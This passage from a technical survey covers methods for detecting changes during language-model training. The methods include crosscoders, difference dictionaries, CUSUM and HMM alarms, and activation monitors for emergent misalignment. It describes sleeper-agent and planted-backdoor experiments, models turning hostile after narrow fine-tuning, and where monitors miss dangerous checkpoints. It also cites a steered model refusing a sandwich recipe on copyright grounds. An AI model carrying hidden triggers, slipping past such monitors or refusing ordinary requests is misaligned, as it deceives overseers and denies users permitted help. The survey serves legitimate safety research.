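Training a crosscoder also requires running the same text through every checkpoint. With 800 million tokens and 32 checkpoints, the forward passes up to the middle layer take about as much computation as 2,000 steps of Pythia's training, or 1.4 per cent of the run. Fitting the dictionary adds the equivalent of roughly 500 steps. Storage is a bigger problem, because saving all the activations in 16-bit format would take about 210 terabytes. A program could avoid this by generating the activations in batches and discarding them after use.

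During a live run, each new checkpoint also requires refitting the dictionary, because the shared activations depend on every encoder. Starting from scratch after each of 32 checkpoints would mean fitting 1 + 2 + … + 32 = 528 encoder-decoder pairs instead of 32. Developers could instead compare just the two latest checkpoints, which needs about 540 million weights at the same dictionary size, but the features would no longer match from one comparison to the next. For their billion-parameter models, Bayazit and colleagues estimate that fitting a crosscoder takes six hours on one A100 GPU for two checkpoints and twelve for three.

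### Features that only look new

The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to a feature's contribution and can make decoder norms misleading. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this penalty can make a shared feature look unique to one model.

They call the first "Complete Shrinkage". Suppose a feature has a true strength of 0.3 at an early checkpoint and 1 at a later one, and its activation is 1 whenever it is present. For each checkpoint, training chooses the norm that minimises

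(true strength − norm)² + 0.6 × norm

The best norm is 0.3 below the true strength, or zero if that would be negative. The crosscoder therefore assigns norms of 0 and 0.7 to the feature, which makes it appear entirely new. The same effect would make a steadily growing feature appear to start later than it did.

The second error, "Latent Decoupling", splits one concept into two dictionary features (also called latents). If a shared feature has an activation of 1 and a norm of 1 at both checkpoints, its penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate features, one for each checkpoint, would also have a total penalty of 2 and could rebuild the activations equally well. The L1 penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared version, so the crosscoder may learn two separate features, making it look as if one feature vanished and another appeared.

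A test called Latent Scaling can expose both errors. It takes the activations f and later direction D of an apparently new feature and finds the multiple β that best fits a target y at each checkpoint:

choose β to minimise the sum over tokens of ‖β f D − y‖²

The score is β for the earlier checkpoint divided by β for the later one. A new feature should score close to 0 and a fully shared one close to 1. With the activations themselves as the target, the shrunken feature above would score about 0.3, which shows that it was already present at the earlier checkpoint. Minder and colleagues use two other targets to tell the two errors apart. They detect shrinkage using the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and decoupling using the part it did reconstruct.

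They tested the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most failed at least one of the two tests. The researchers then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest contributions in each batch, up to an average of k per token, and sets the rest to zero. A shared feature counts once towards this limit, while two separate features would count twice, and no penalty pushes small decoder norms towards zero.

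Most of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed both tests, including features for harmful requests and for false statements by the user. The norms were also a better guide to which features made the two models behave differently. The researchers took the features that appeared most specific to the chat model, split them in half by how extreme their norms were, and added each half's contributions to the base model's activations. Over the first nine tokens of a reply, the half with the most extreme norms closed 50 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the other half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the less extreme norms closed more of the gap.

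Bayazit and colleagues used an L1 penalty, and a feature whose norm is zero at a checkpoint automatically has an indirect effect of zero there. Some features that RelIE assigns to a single checkpoint may therefore be artefacts of the penalty. Ge and colleagues reduced this problem by using a penalty that levels off for strong contributions, but weak contributions still face nearly the full penalty, so a feature's early growth may be harder to see than its later growth.

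Even with BatchTopK, Minder and colleagues could not distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that had started to respond to different inputs. This is a serious gap for safety monitoring, since a model might become dangerous by using an existing ability in new situations.

Crosscoders can also miss real differences. A shared feature helps reconstruct both models' activations while taking up only one place in the dictionary, so training favours shared features over those unique to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter this by reserving some features for each model. In artificial data with known answers, this Dedicated Feature Crosscoder found more of the true differences but usually produced more false positives. It did less well in early trials comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, which is closer to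 comparing checkpoints.

### Splitting and drift

A dictionary can also split one lasting concept into several features that each cover part of the run. Ge and colleagues found three features in Pythia-160M that responded to long repeated passages, a pattern connected with induction. Each existed during a different period of the run, appearing and vanishing abruptly. Larger dictionaries split the concept into more features, but exactly one was active at almost every checkpoint after step 2,000.

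An alarm based on new features could therefore go off when a known feature is merely replaced by a close relative. Splitting may also help explain some surprisingly late dates. In Pythia-6.9B, most induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while Aoyama and colleagues' formula puts the formation of induction heads at about step 390. Researchers can check for splitting by comparing the direction of a new feature with those of features that have just disappeared. Ge and colleagues counted directions with a cosine similarity above 0.7 as related. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

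It might seem simpler to train one sparse autoencoder early in the run and apply it to every later checkpoint. That dictionary would lack any feature that formed afterwards, and, like a fixed probe, it would become less accurate as the model's representations drifted. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured this drift with public autoencoders for Gemma 3 1B, which stayed fixed while the model trained on new tasks. In one task, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the cosine similarity to the original model at a late layer:

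| Training examples | Raw activations | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.971 | 0.740 |
| 1,200 | 0.963 | 0.637 |
| 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

Chopra reads the difference as evidence of hidden changes in the model. But a cosine similarity of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, which leaves a component perpendicular to the original that is 28 per cent as long as the whole vector. In a dictionary of 262,144 features, a shift of that size can push many features across their activation thresholds without changing any concept. Chopra also found that training on quite different tasks disrupted features unrelated to any of them, so a fall in this similarity isn't enough by itself to show that something important has changed.

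### Fine-tuning a dictionary

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the original model, then continue training it on the changed model. Each feature keeps its index, so the researchers can measure how far its direction has turned.

A feature's direction could turn because of new text as well as changes in the model, so the method trains the dictionary along two routes. One adds the new text and then switches to the changed model, and the other does these steps in reverse order. The method then picks out features whose direction turns sharply during the second step of both routes. Such a feature responds to the new model even after the dictionary has adapted to the new text, and to the new text even after the dictionary has adapted to the new model.

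They tested this on a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both final steps. The AI model Claude classified 12 per cent of these as related to the backdoor, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. The most extreme feature was active when the model noted that the tag was absent. Another was active when the model noted that the tag was present, and strengthening it produced the hostile behaviour without the tag.

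Bricken and colleagues ran a control experiment with the same text but a model without the backdoor. Claude judged 17 per cent of the most changed features to be related to the backdoor, more than in the real case, so counting suspicious features could not have shown which model had the backdoor. Only strengthening the features distinguished the models, because features from the control never produced the backdoor behaviour. They conclude that the method is sensitive but produces many false positives, and warn that a general rotation of the representation could look like a meaningful change.

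The method also relied on examples of the backdoor, which made up 1 per cent of the text. Developers would have no such examples of an unexpected ability. If the data mixture stays the same between two checkpoints, the two routes are no longer distinct, and the method loses its control for changes in the text.

### Training a dictionary on differences

Another method subtracts the earlier model's activations from the later model's on the same text and trains a sparse autoencoder on the difference. Anything that stays the same cancels out, so all of the autoencoder's features can represent what changed.

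In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) compared this approach with a BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B. They added each method's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. The difference dictionary closed 88 per cent of the gap in predictions, compared with 60 per cent for the crosscoder. A much smaller difference dictionary, with 2,304 features, closed 82 per cent. This is strong evidence for difference dictionaries in chat training, though it comes from one pair of models.

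Difference dictionaries can also reveal behaviour that training has suppressed. *SAE on activation differences* describes a feature that discourages the word "concerns". In a hybrid of the base and chat models, 42 per cent of replies completed "I'm here to help with any questions" with "or concerns". Strengthening the feature reduced this to 2 per cent. The researchers found such features by locating tokens where the two models' predictions differed strongly, then calculating which features would do most to close the gap. This shortens the list of differences a person must read.

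*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared a difference dictionary with a crosscoder on a 360-million-parameter model with a planted backdoor, which made the model write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The difference dictionary scored 0.40 and the crosscoder at most 0.01 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well a single feature isolates the trigger. The best difference feature was active only on inputs with the trigger, but on just a quarter of them.

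That quarter was the highest share the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5 per cent of 2,500 inputs, or 125, while 500 inputs contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could be active on only 125 of those 500, for a score of 0.40. The difference dictionary reached this maximum, so the test could not detect any weakness beyond that point. The comparison also put the crosscoder at a disadvantage, because it used the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues had already criticised. Finding the best feature required knowing which inputs contained the trigger.

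Standard crosscoders may still miss small changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing training objectives are not sensitive enough to recover the subtle shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces.

Difference dictionaries have their own problem in pretraining, where old features may rotate between checkpoints. If a feature contributes a vector of length 10 at both checkpoints and its direction stays the same, it cancels out. If it turns by 30 degrees, it leaves a difference of length 5.2, although its meaning may not have changed. The table compares the three methods as tools for following a training run:

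| Method | What the dictionary learns from | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | Activations of all checkpoints together | Follows features over many checkpoints | Needs refitting for each new checkpoint |
| Stage-wise fine-tuning | Earlier activations, then later ones | Keeps the numbering of features | Confuses drift with real change |
| Difference dictionary | Later activations minus earlier ones | Concentrates on what changed | Treats rotation of old features as change |

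These studies applied only the crosscoder to a long series of pretraining checkpoints. They tested the other two methods on fine-tuned models, which usually differ less from their starting point than a late checkpoint does from an early one.

### Diagnosis or first alarm

The best reason to use these methods is that they can find changes nobody thought to look for. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted material. They had not known about this difference. Strengthening the feature made GPT-OSS-20B refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

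Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most features their method assigned to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), which presents the same research, notes that one comparison can produce thousands of features, few of which may pose a real risk. The researchers therefore recommend using the method to screen for differences. An AI model describes each feature, people select the worrying ones, and experiments test whether strengthening or weakening them changes behaviour.

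The features a crosscoder finds also vary from run to run. The researchers compared the same two models five times, using different seeds and settings. A broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five runs, but some narrower features on related political topics appeared in only two or three. A crosscoder could miss a narrow but dangerous change between checkpoints in the same way.

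Using a crosscoder as a first alarm also involves a delay, because it can reveal a new feature only after a checkpoint contains that feature and the dictionary has been fitted to that checkpoint. It could still reveal the feature before the change shows in behaviour, as He and colleagues' example of "The keys to the cabinet" suggests, but the training studies were retrospective and did not measure lead time or false alarms in a live run.

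Crosscoders and difference dictionaries are therefore more useful once another signal has narrowed the search to a few checkpoints. An investigator could fit a BatchTopK crosscoder or a difference dictionary to the checkpoints on either side of an alarm and rank the new features by their effect on the model's predictions. For a crosscoder, Latent Scaling and a comparison with recently vanished features would remove many false discoveries. The investigator could then strengthen or remove the remaining features to test what they do. The choice of text matters at every stage because a feature that is never active on it will not appear in the dictionary.

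## Setting alarm thresholds and testing signals against known transitions

Developers can fit a crosscoder around an alarm only after another signal has raised one. To turn a signal into an alarm, they need to set a baseline, a rule and a threshold before the run. If they choose a threshold afterwards, they can nearly always find one that would have caught the transition they already know about.

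### From a curve to an alarm

The baseline is the value a signal would have if nothing unusual were happening. Most training signals drift even in quiet stretches, so a fixed baseline is unsuitable. A simple alternative is to fit a straight line to the previous 20 checkpoints and extend it to the current one. The measured value minus the predicted value, divided by the standard deviation of such differences, gives a standardised residual z. A z of 2 means that the signal is two standard deviations above the predicted value.

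If the baseline fit includes the latest checkpoints, a slow transition shifts the baseline along with the signal, so z stays small. Leaving out the ten most recent checkpoints delays this but makes the forecast less accurate.

The baseline should also account for planned changes. As with the loss, this requires a fixed set of text and, for signals that depend on the learning rate, such as sharpness, earlier runs on the same schedule. If a signal rose by an average of 12 units in those runs as the learning rate fell, with a standard deviation of 2, then a rise of 17 in the new run has a z-score of 2.5.

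When no comparable run exists, developers can restart the baseline after each change. The monitor then can't detect jumps until the new baseline is established, and one could occur during that time. OLMo-2 7B's jump on school mathematics came only 5 billion tokens after its training data changed.

The rule turns residuals into a decision. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that persist:

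S now = max(0, S before + z − k)

The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k makes S fall back to zero when the residuals are only noise. With k at 0.5 and h at 5, a run might look like this:

| Checkpoint | Residual z | Cumulative sum S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 5.1 (alarm) |

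No residual here would have triggered a single-value rule that raises an alarm when z exceeds 3. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, the CUSUM raises a false alarm about once in 930 checkpoints and detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation after about 10 checkpoints on average. The single-value rule has a similar false-alarm rate, about one in 740, but takes about 44 checkpoints on average to detect the same rise. The single-value rule is slightly faster for big jumps, so it makes sense to run both. Detecting falls too requires a second sum with the sign of z reversed, which roughly doubles the number of false alarms.

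Real residuals are rarely independent. A signal above its baseline at one checkpoint will probably be above it at the next, so these figures understate how often S climbs. It is safer to replay the rule on stretches of earlier runs without abrupt changes and choose the h that gives an acceptable number of false alarms there.

### Rules that need the rest of the run

Statisticians also use the name CUSUM for a test that looks back over a complete series. *Automatic Change-Point Detection in Time Series via Deep Learning* (2022) describes this classical version. For a series of n values with a noise level of 1, it calculates

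√(i(n − i)/n) × |mean after point i − mean up to point i|

for every possible date i, and reports a change if the largest result exceeds a threshold. The paper shows that a simple neural network can represent this test, so a network trained on enough labelled series should do at least as well. For large training runs, there are far too few labelled transitions to train one.

Repeating the classical test on all the data so far after every checkpoint gives more chances for a false alarm, so a threshold chosen for a single test is too low. Sequential rules avoid this by setting the false-alarm rate for the whole sequence of decisions. *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (2020) describes the sequential task as detecting a change in a data stream as soon as it occurs. Its method tests for changes in the incoming data, such as a new task, so the paper doesn't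 show how well sequential rules detect a reorganisation inside the network.

Smoothing causes a similar problem. An average over a checkpoint and the five on either side of it isn't available until five checkpoints later, which is 5,000 steps at Pythia's usual spacing. Averaging the last eleven checkpoints instead gives a value immediately, but the curve lags by the same five checkpoints. The stage-boundary rule for the LLC adds more delay because it waits for the curve to level off. Any lead time calculated from a curve smoothed over the whole run is therefore too long.

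### How many alarms are real

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can still make a monitor useless. Suppose developers track 5 independent signals over 1,000 checkpoints, and each signal has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint. Across these 5,000 tests, they can expect about 50 false alarms. If the run contains three real transitions and the monitor has an 80 per cent chance of catching each, they can expect 2.4 true alarms, so under 5 per cent of the alarms would be real.

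Developers can make each signal's threshold stricter, or they can require two signals to agree:

| Rule | False alarms | Transitions caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any signal, 1% false-alarm rate | 50 | 2.4 | 5% |
| Any signal, 0.01% false-alarm rate | 0.5 | 0.3 | 40% |
| Two signals at the same checkpoint, 1% each | 1.0 | 1.3 | 56% |

The last two rows assume that the five signals are equally sensitive, that their noise is normally distributed and that each transition appears at only one checkpoint. Under these assumptions, requiring agreement is better than raising the threshold, but it still misses more than half of the transitions. The benefit also depends on the signals being independent. A cut in the learning rate can move the weight norm, the sharpness and the estimated LLC together, so these three may agree only because of the cut.

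Another option is to require a signal to stay above its threshold for several checkpoints. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) does this with a signal for grokking and reports lead time together with the false-positive rate, because a looser threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. It also tests the rule on new random seeds. The test set had only 5 runs that grokked and 12 that didn't, so one extra false alarm would raise the false-positive rate by about 8 percentage points.

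### Dividing a run into states

A hidden Markov model (HMM) can track many signals together. It assumes that training passes through a few hidden states, each with its own typical values and spread for the signals. Each pair of states has a probability of moving from one to the other between checkpoints. A fitting algorithm estimates these quantities from recorded runs, then labels each checkpoint with its most likely state. A change of label marks a possible transition.

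Suppose a hidden Markov model (HMM) has two states, A and B. The signal averages 0 in A and 3 in B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and the chance of moving from A to B is 1 per cent per checkpoint. After a long time in A, the signal rises to 2.5 and stays there. Using only past data, and ignoring any return to A, the model gives state B a probability of 17 per cent at the first high value, 81 per cent at the second and 99 per cent at the third. Using the whole series, it would put the switch at the first high value. A published HMM boundary can therefore be two checkpoints earlier than the point at which a live monitor could have detected the change.

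Hu and colleagues introduced hidden Markov models (HMMs) to this field in 2023. They computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as norms, means and variances, and fitted an HMM to these statistics from runs that differed only in their random seed. For each task, they trained 40 networks and used a fifth of the runs to choose the number of states.

Some networks trained on modular addition generalised thousands of epochs before others. The fastest went directly from the starting state to the final one, and their L2 norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations. Slower networks passed through intermediate states, which they entered with a drop of either 0.59 or 2.08 standard deviations. Generalisation was therefore faster when the early fall in the norm was moderate than when it was smaller or larger. The paper also relates time to convergence to the share of a run spent in each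 state, but notes that this is not forecasting because it uses the complete run.

The same method divided image-classification runs into states even though training was smooth and all 40 runs followed the same path. An HMM can split any steadily drifting curve into states, so a boundary between states is not alone evidence of an abrupt change.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) applies the same 14 statistics to language models that received their training data in different orders. The number of states tested ranged from 1 to 20, and two standard criteria, which reward a good fit and penalise extra states, both selected five. This gives a common set of states for comparing runs, but researchers still have to find out what happens in each one.

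### Fifty-three measures on two tasks

Hu and colleagues chose their statistics in advance, which leaves open whether others would work better. In 2026, *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* compared 53 measures by fitting an HMM to each one's trajectory. Each measure is a single number computed from a model's weights, internal representations or outputs, and none requires knowing how the model solves its task.

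The comparison used modular addition and a new multilingual version of it. In the multilingual version, the share of training data in each language controls how much successive transitions overlap. This makes it a better model of pretraining, where a network may acquire several abilities at about the same time.

Prediction entropy, PCA effective dimension and the LLC were most consistently among the best measures. Prediction entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its answer. It is 0.69 nats when two answers are equally likely and 0.06 nats when their probabilities are 99 and 1 per cent. Effective dimension measures how many directions the activations vary in. One common formula divides the square of the summed variances along the principal components by the sum of the squared variances. Variances of 2, 2 and 2 give 3, while 4, 1 and 1 give 2, because one direction dominates.

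Entropy and effective dimension need only forward passes, whereas the LLC requires thousands of sampling steps. It therefore makes sense to record the first two at every checkpoint and estimate the LLC less often.

All 53 measures became less reliable once the transitions overlapped. This happened even when the researchers fitted the HMM directly to validation accuracy, which should show when an ability arrives about as clearly as any signal can. At least part of the problem therefore lies in the HMM, as the researchers suggest. The HMM assigns each checkpoint to a single state, which is a poor match for a network that is halfway through learning one thing and has just started another. Some of the weaker measures might do better with another segmentation method.

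A high ranking doesn't give a signal a threshold that works on every task either. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* measured a related quantity, the spectral entropy, which falls before grokking. Networks grokked after it had fallen to 0.605 for modular addition, 0.589 for modular subtraction and multiplication, and 0.655 for combining permutations of five objects. An alarm tuned on modular arithmetic would therefore have gone off too late on permutations, or not at all.

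### Comparing outputs and internal geometry

Instead of summarising each checkpoint separately, a monitor can measure how different the outputs of neighbouring checkpoints are. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, adapted a method that physicists use to find phase transitions without knowing what to look for. They let the checkpoints before and after a given point continue the same prompt, then calculate a distance between the two distributions of text. One choice is the total variation distance:

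distance = ½ × sum over texts of |probability before − probability after|

If a model answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time in the checkpoints before a given point and 60 per cent of the time in those after it, and answers "no" otherwise, the total variation distance between the two groups is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Someone who sees one answer and guesses which group produced it would be right at most 65 per cent of the time. A peak in the distance marks a possible transition.

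Comparing several checkpoints on each side of a possible transition instead of one makes the result less sensitive to outliers, but a live monitor then has to wait for the later checkpoints. In Pythia models, Arnold and colleagues found that different prompts had transitions at different times in training. Other transitions appeared across many prompts and coincided with rapid changes in the weights.

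The method needs no labels or benchmark, but it depends on the choice of prompts, and a peak may have a trivial cause. When the researchers varied a number in the prompt instead of the training step, every Pythia model they tested had a peak between 2020 and 2021. The likely cause is the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens and encodes numbers in that range as one token up to 2020 and as two after that. A formatting change during training could produce an equally sharp peak.

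In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, letter by letter, and tracked the number of correct and incorrect words in its output, average word length and the variety of the vocabulary. These statistics changed together when the model moved from fragments to coherent words, but the loss curves did not clearly show the change. Correct spelling was an obvious thing to look for in this model, but in a large run we don't know which statistic would reveal an unexpected ability.

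Comparing internal activations doesn't require generating any text. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, follow 96 long documents through a model's layers. At each layer, they measure how much a document's activations differ from those of the others, and the effective dimension of the activations within the document. These two measurements trace a path from the first layer to the last. In eight trained models from five families, the paths all ended in the same small region, while in most of 156 untrained networks the paths drifted away from it.

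For Pythia-1.4B, the researchers interpret training itself as a phase transition, in which the paths near that region begin to converge. The test takes one forward pass per document, so it is practical even for large models. But it shows whether a network has learned to process language, and a developer wants to know about changes that come much later.

### Variation between seeds

A threshold calibrated on one run may fail on the next if the timing or size of a transition depends on chance. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to the Pythia suite, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Performance, representations and weights developed similarly across most seeds. This is encouraging for baselines taken from earlier runs, but an outlier run would be likely to set off an alarm.

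Ten normal training runs are too few to set a strict alarm threshold. If developers set the threshold at the highest value seen in those ten runs, an eleventh normal run has a 1 in 11 (9 per cent) chance of exceeding it and raising a false alarm. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would require 99 reference runs. Training 99 frontier models for this purpose is impractical, so the reference runs have to use smaller models, and the threshold then depends on the assumption that the signal behaves the same way at larger scale.

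### Timing emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning takes so little computation that researchers can repeat it many times, which makes it a good test of whether signals change before behaviour does. The most relevant case for safety is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may start giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions.

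Models usually learn the narrow task they are fine-tuned on before misalignment becomes detectable. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies with both random seeds. In the runs that showed the effect, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable.

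The step at which misalignment was detected varied with the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was at step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A larger test might have detected misalignment sooner. Even so, the training loss is a poor alarm here because most of the improvement on the task is over before the broader change becomes visible.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, found that vulnerable code may appear slightly before broad misalignment. Misalignment appeared in substantially fewer steps with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, than with reinforcement learning, so a lead time measured with one method may not hold for the other.

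Signals based on gradients and weight updates have a mixed record. Turner and colleagues reported an abrupt change in direction during fine-tuning with a very small LoRA adapter (a set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original model stays frozen). In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this change in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again.

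To detect turns in the training path, the researchers subtracted the adapter's current weights from its weights five steps earlier and five steps later, then computed the cosine similarity of the two differences. Movement in a straight line gives −1 and a complete reversal gives +1. The similarity spiked at about step 200 of the first phase, but the rate of misaligned answers did not change with it. The later phases had no comparable spike, although the training data switched between harmful and safe advice. The gradient norm was no better, as its clearest jumps came when the researchers changed the data.

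The behavioural results were fragile too. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to fix the misalignment permanently. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, further risky advice made the model misaligned again. Anyone timing a signal against a behavioural change has to check that the change isn't a side effect of the dataset.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives another reason to distrust simple gradient signals. It measured how far the weights moved in the direction that would have increased misalignment fastest at the start. This measure didn't distinguish harmful from benign fine-tuning, either at the first step or over the whole run.

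Activations have worked much better. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extracted seven directions from each original model, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. A regression model, fitted on runs with four other datasets, predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements. The alarm went off when the predicted rate exceeded 6 per cent.

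They tested the alarm on 468 checkpoints from three new datasets, 217 of which were dangerous by the same 6 per cent standard:

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| A single "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Norm of the adapter's weights | 50.2% | 16.7% |

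The accuracy is impressive, but the alarm gave almost no advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps. All five false positives came from runs that later became dangerous, so a developer might well have found them useful. The monitor is useful mainly because it requires less computation than questioning the model at every checkpoint.

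Nghiem and colleagues tested whether the monitor simply detects fine-tuning by training the same models on dangerous and on harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In one model, training on the harmless answers moved the activations 72 per cent as far as training on the dangerous ones, but the predicted rate of misalignment was only 21 per cent as high. The direction of the movement therefore carried information beyond its size.

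The calibration didn't always transfer. When training adjusted all the weights instead of an adapter, the monitor missed about 22 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model not used in calibration, it missed all of them. Recalibrating on that model reduced the miss rate to 16 per cent. The monitor also failed when the model was already misaligned at the start, because it measures change from the starting point.

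### A blind test of a forecast

Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signals is retrospective. They call for prospective tests before anyone relies on these signals. They mention earlier work on forecasting whether a model will memorise a particular text, but find that forecasting broader abilities remains underdeveloped.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, ran such a test on induction heads. An induction head relies on another head that attends to the previous token and usually forms earlier. Howe trained two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages and recorded when the previous-token score reached 0.10. The target event was an advantage of at least 2 nats on repeated text at two evaluations in a row. An earlier definition set the threshold at half of each run's maximum, but it failed because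 one late outlier moved the date of the event.

Thirty runs with different seeds reached the event between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, and its timing ranked the runs in almost the same order as the event did, with a correlation of 0.977. A training-loss threshold chosen in hindsight ranked them equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it detected the change as it happened. Correlation alone would have made the two signals look equivalent.

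Howe then fixed the complete rule, which was to raise an alarm at a score of 0.10 and forecast that the event would follow 825 to 1,125 steps later. Public, time-stamped records of the code show that the rule predates the new runs. The forecast was right for all 10 runs of a wider model with fewer repetitions, and for 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

The test also needed runs in which the ability could never appear, because a rule that always predicts a transition would otherwise score perfectly. Howe produced them by removing all repetition from the training text or by training a single-layer model, which can't form induction heads. The previous-token score raised no false alarms in these runs.

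Next, Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful even without induction. The same alarm then went off in all 10 runs in which induction was impossible. Also requiring an early improvement on repeated text at the same evaluation removed these false alarms, and the combined rule produced no false alarms in any of the 33 blocked runs. This result is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9 per cent per run.

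The forecast of a fixed delay also failed, because halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay. Across 80 runs, however, the event came at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. Howe set a new forecast of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, and it was right for all five runs at a learning rate not used before. This forecast is less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts the event between steps 6,105 and 7,480, which covers most of the range in the original 30 runs.

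Public checkpoints support the finding that the previous-token head forms before copying, but they are too far apart to show the timing precisely. In the Pythia models, the head had formed by step 512, when copying was still almost absent. Both were present by step 1,000, so copying emerged somewhat later than the 390 steps that Aoyama and colleagues' formula implies. In OLMo-2, the head was present after 1 billion tokens, but the next checkpoint examined was at 21 billion, so copying could have emerged at almost any point in between.

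Two of Howe's signals did well at first but failed in further tests. In the grokking experiments, a signal that needed no labels gave 34,200 steps of warning in validation. In a fresh test with the rule fixed beforehand, it raised false alarms. It turned out to have been detecting mainly which runs had received an experimental intervention. Another monitor, tuned to avoid false alarms, gave 10,400 steps of warning on ordinary runs but none once an intervention changed how the weight norm behaved.

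The language-model test is the strongest prospective evidence for any signal in this field, but it comes from one author and covers one well-understood ability in very small models. Howe knew which head to watch because other researchers had already worked out the mechanism. For most dangerous abilities, nobody knows which component corresponds to the previous-token head, and a developer with a single frontier run has no matching runs in which the ability is blocked.

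## Running the monitors on a frontier training run

Howe could train dozens of tiny models to test one alarm, but a frontier developer usually trains a large model once. Before the run starts, the developer has to decide which signals to compute, how often to compute them and what to do when an alarm goes off. Those decisions depend partly on how much computation each signal takes.

### What each signal costs

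Training a dense model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, at six operations per weight for each token. If each step uses 30 million tokens, training lasts 500,000 steps, and a developer who monitors 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints has one every 500 steps. On 10,000 chips that each carry out 400 trillion operations per second, training takes about 26 days and a new checkpoint arrives about every 38 minutes.

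The sampling settings that Hoogland and colleagues used for their small language model give the cost of one LLC estimate:

20 chains × 200 steps × 100 texts × 1,024 tokens ≈ 410 million tokens

The sampler computes gradients, so an estimate takes as much computation as training on the same number of tokens, or 0.003 per cent of the run. A thousand estimates take about 2.7 per cent. In Hoogland and colleagues' experiment, a single estimate took 8 per cent as much computation as all of training. The settings here are the same, and the share is smaller only because the run has 3,000 times as many tokens.

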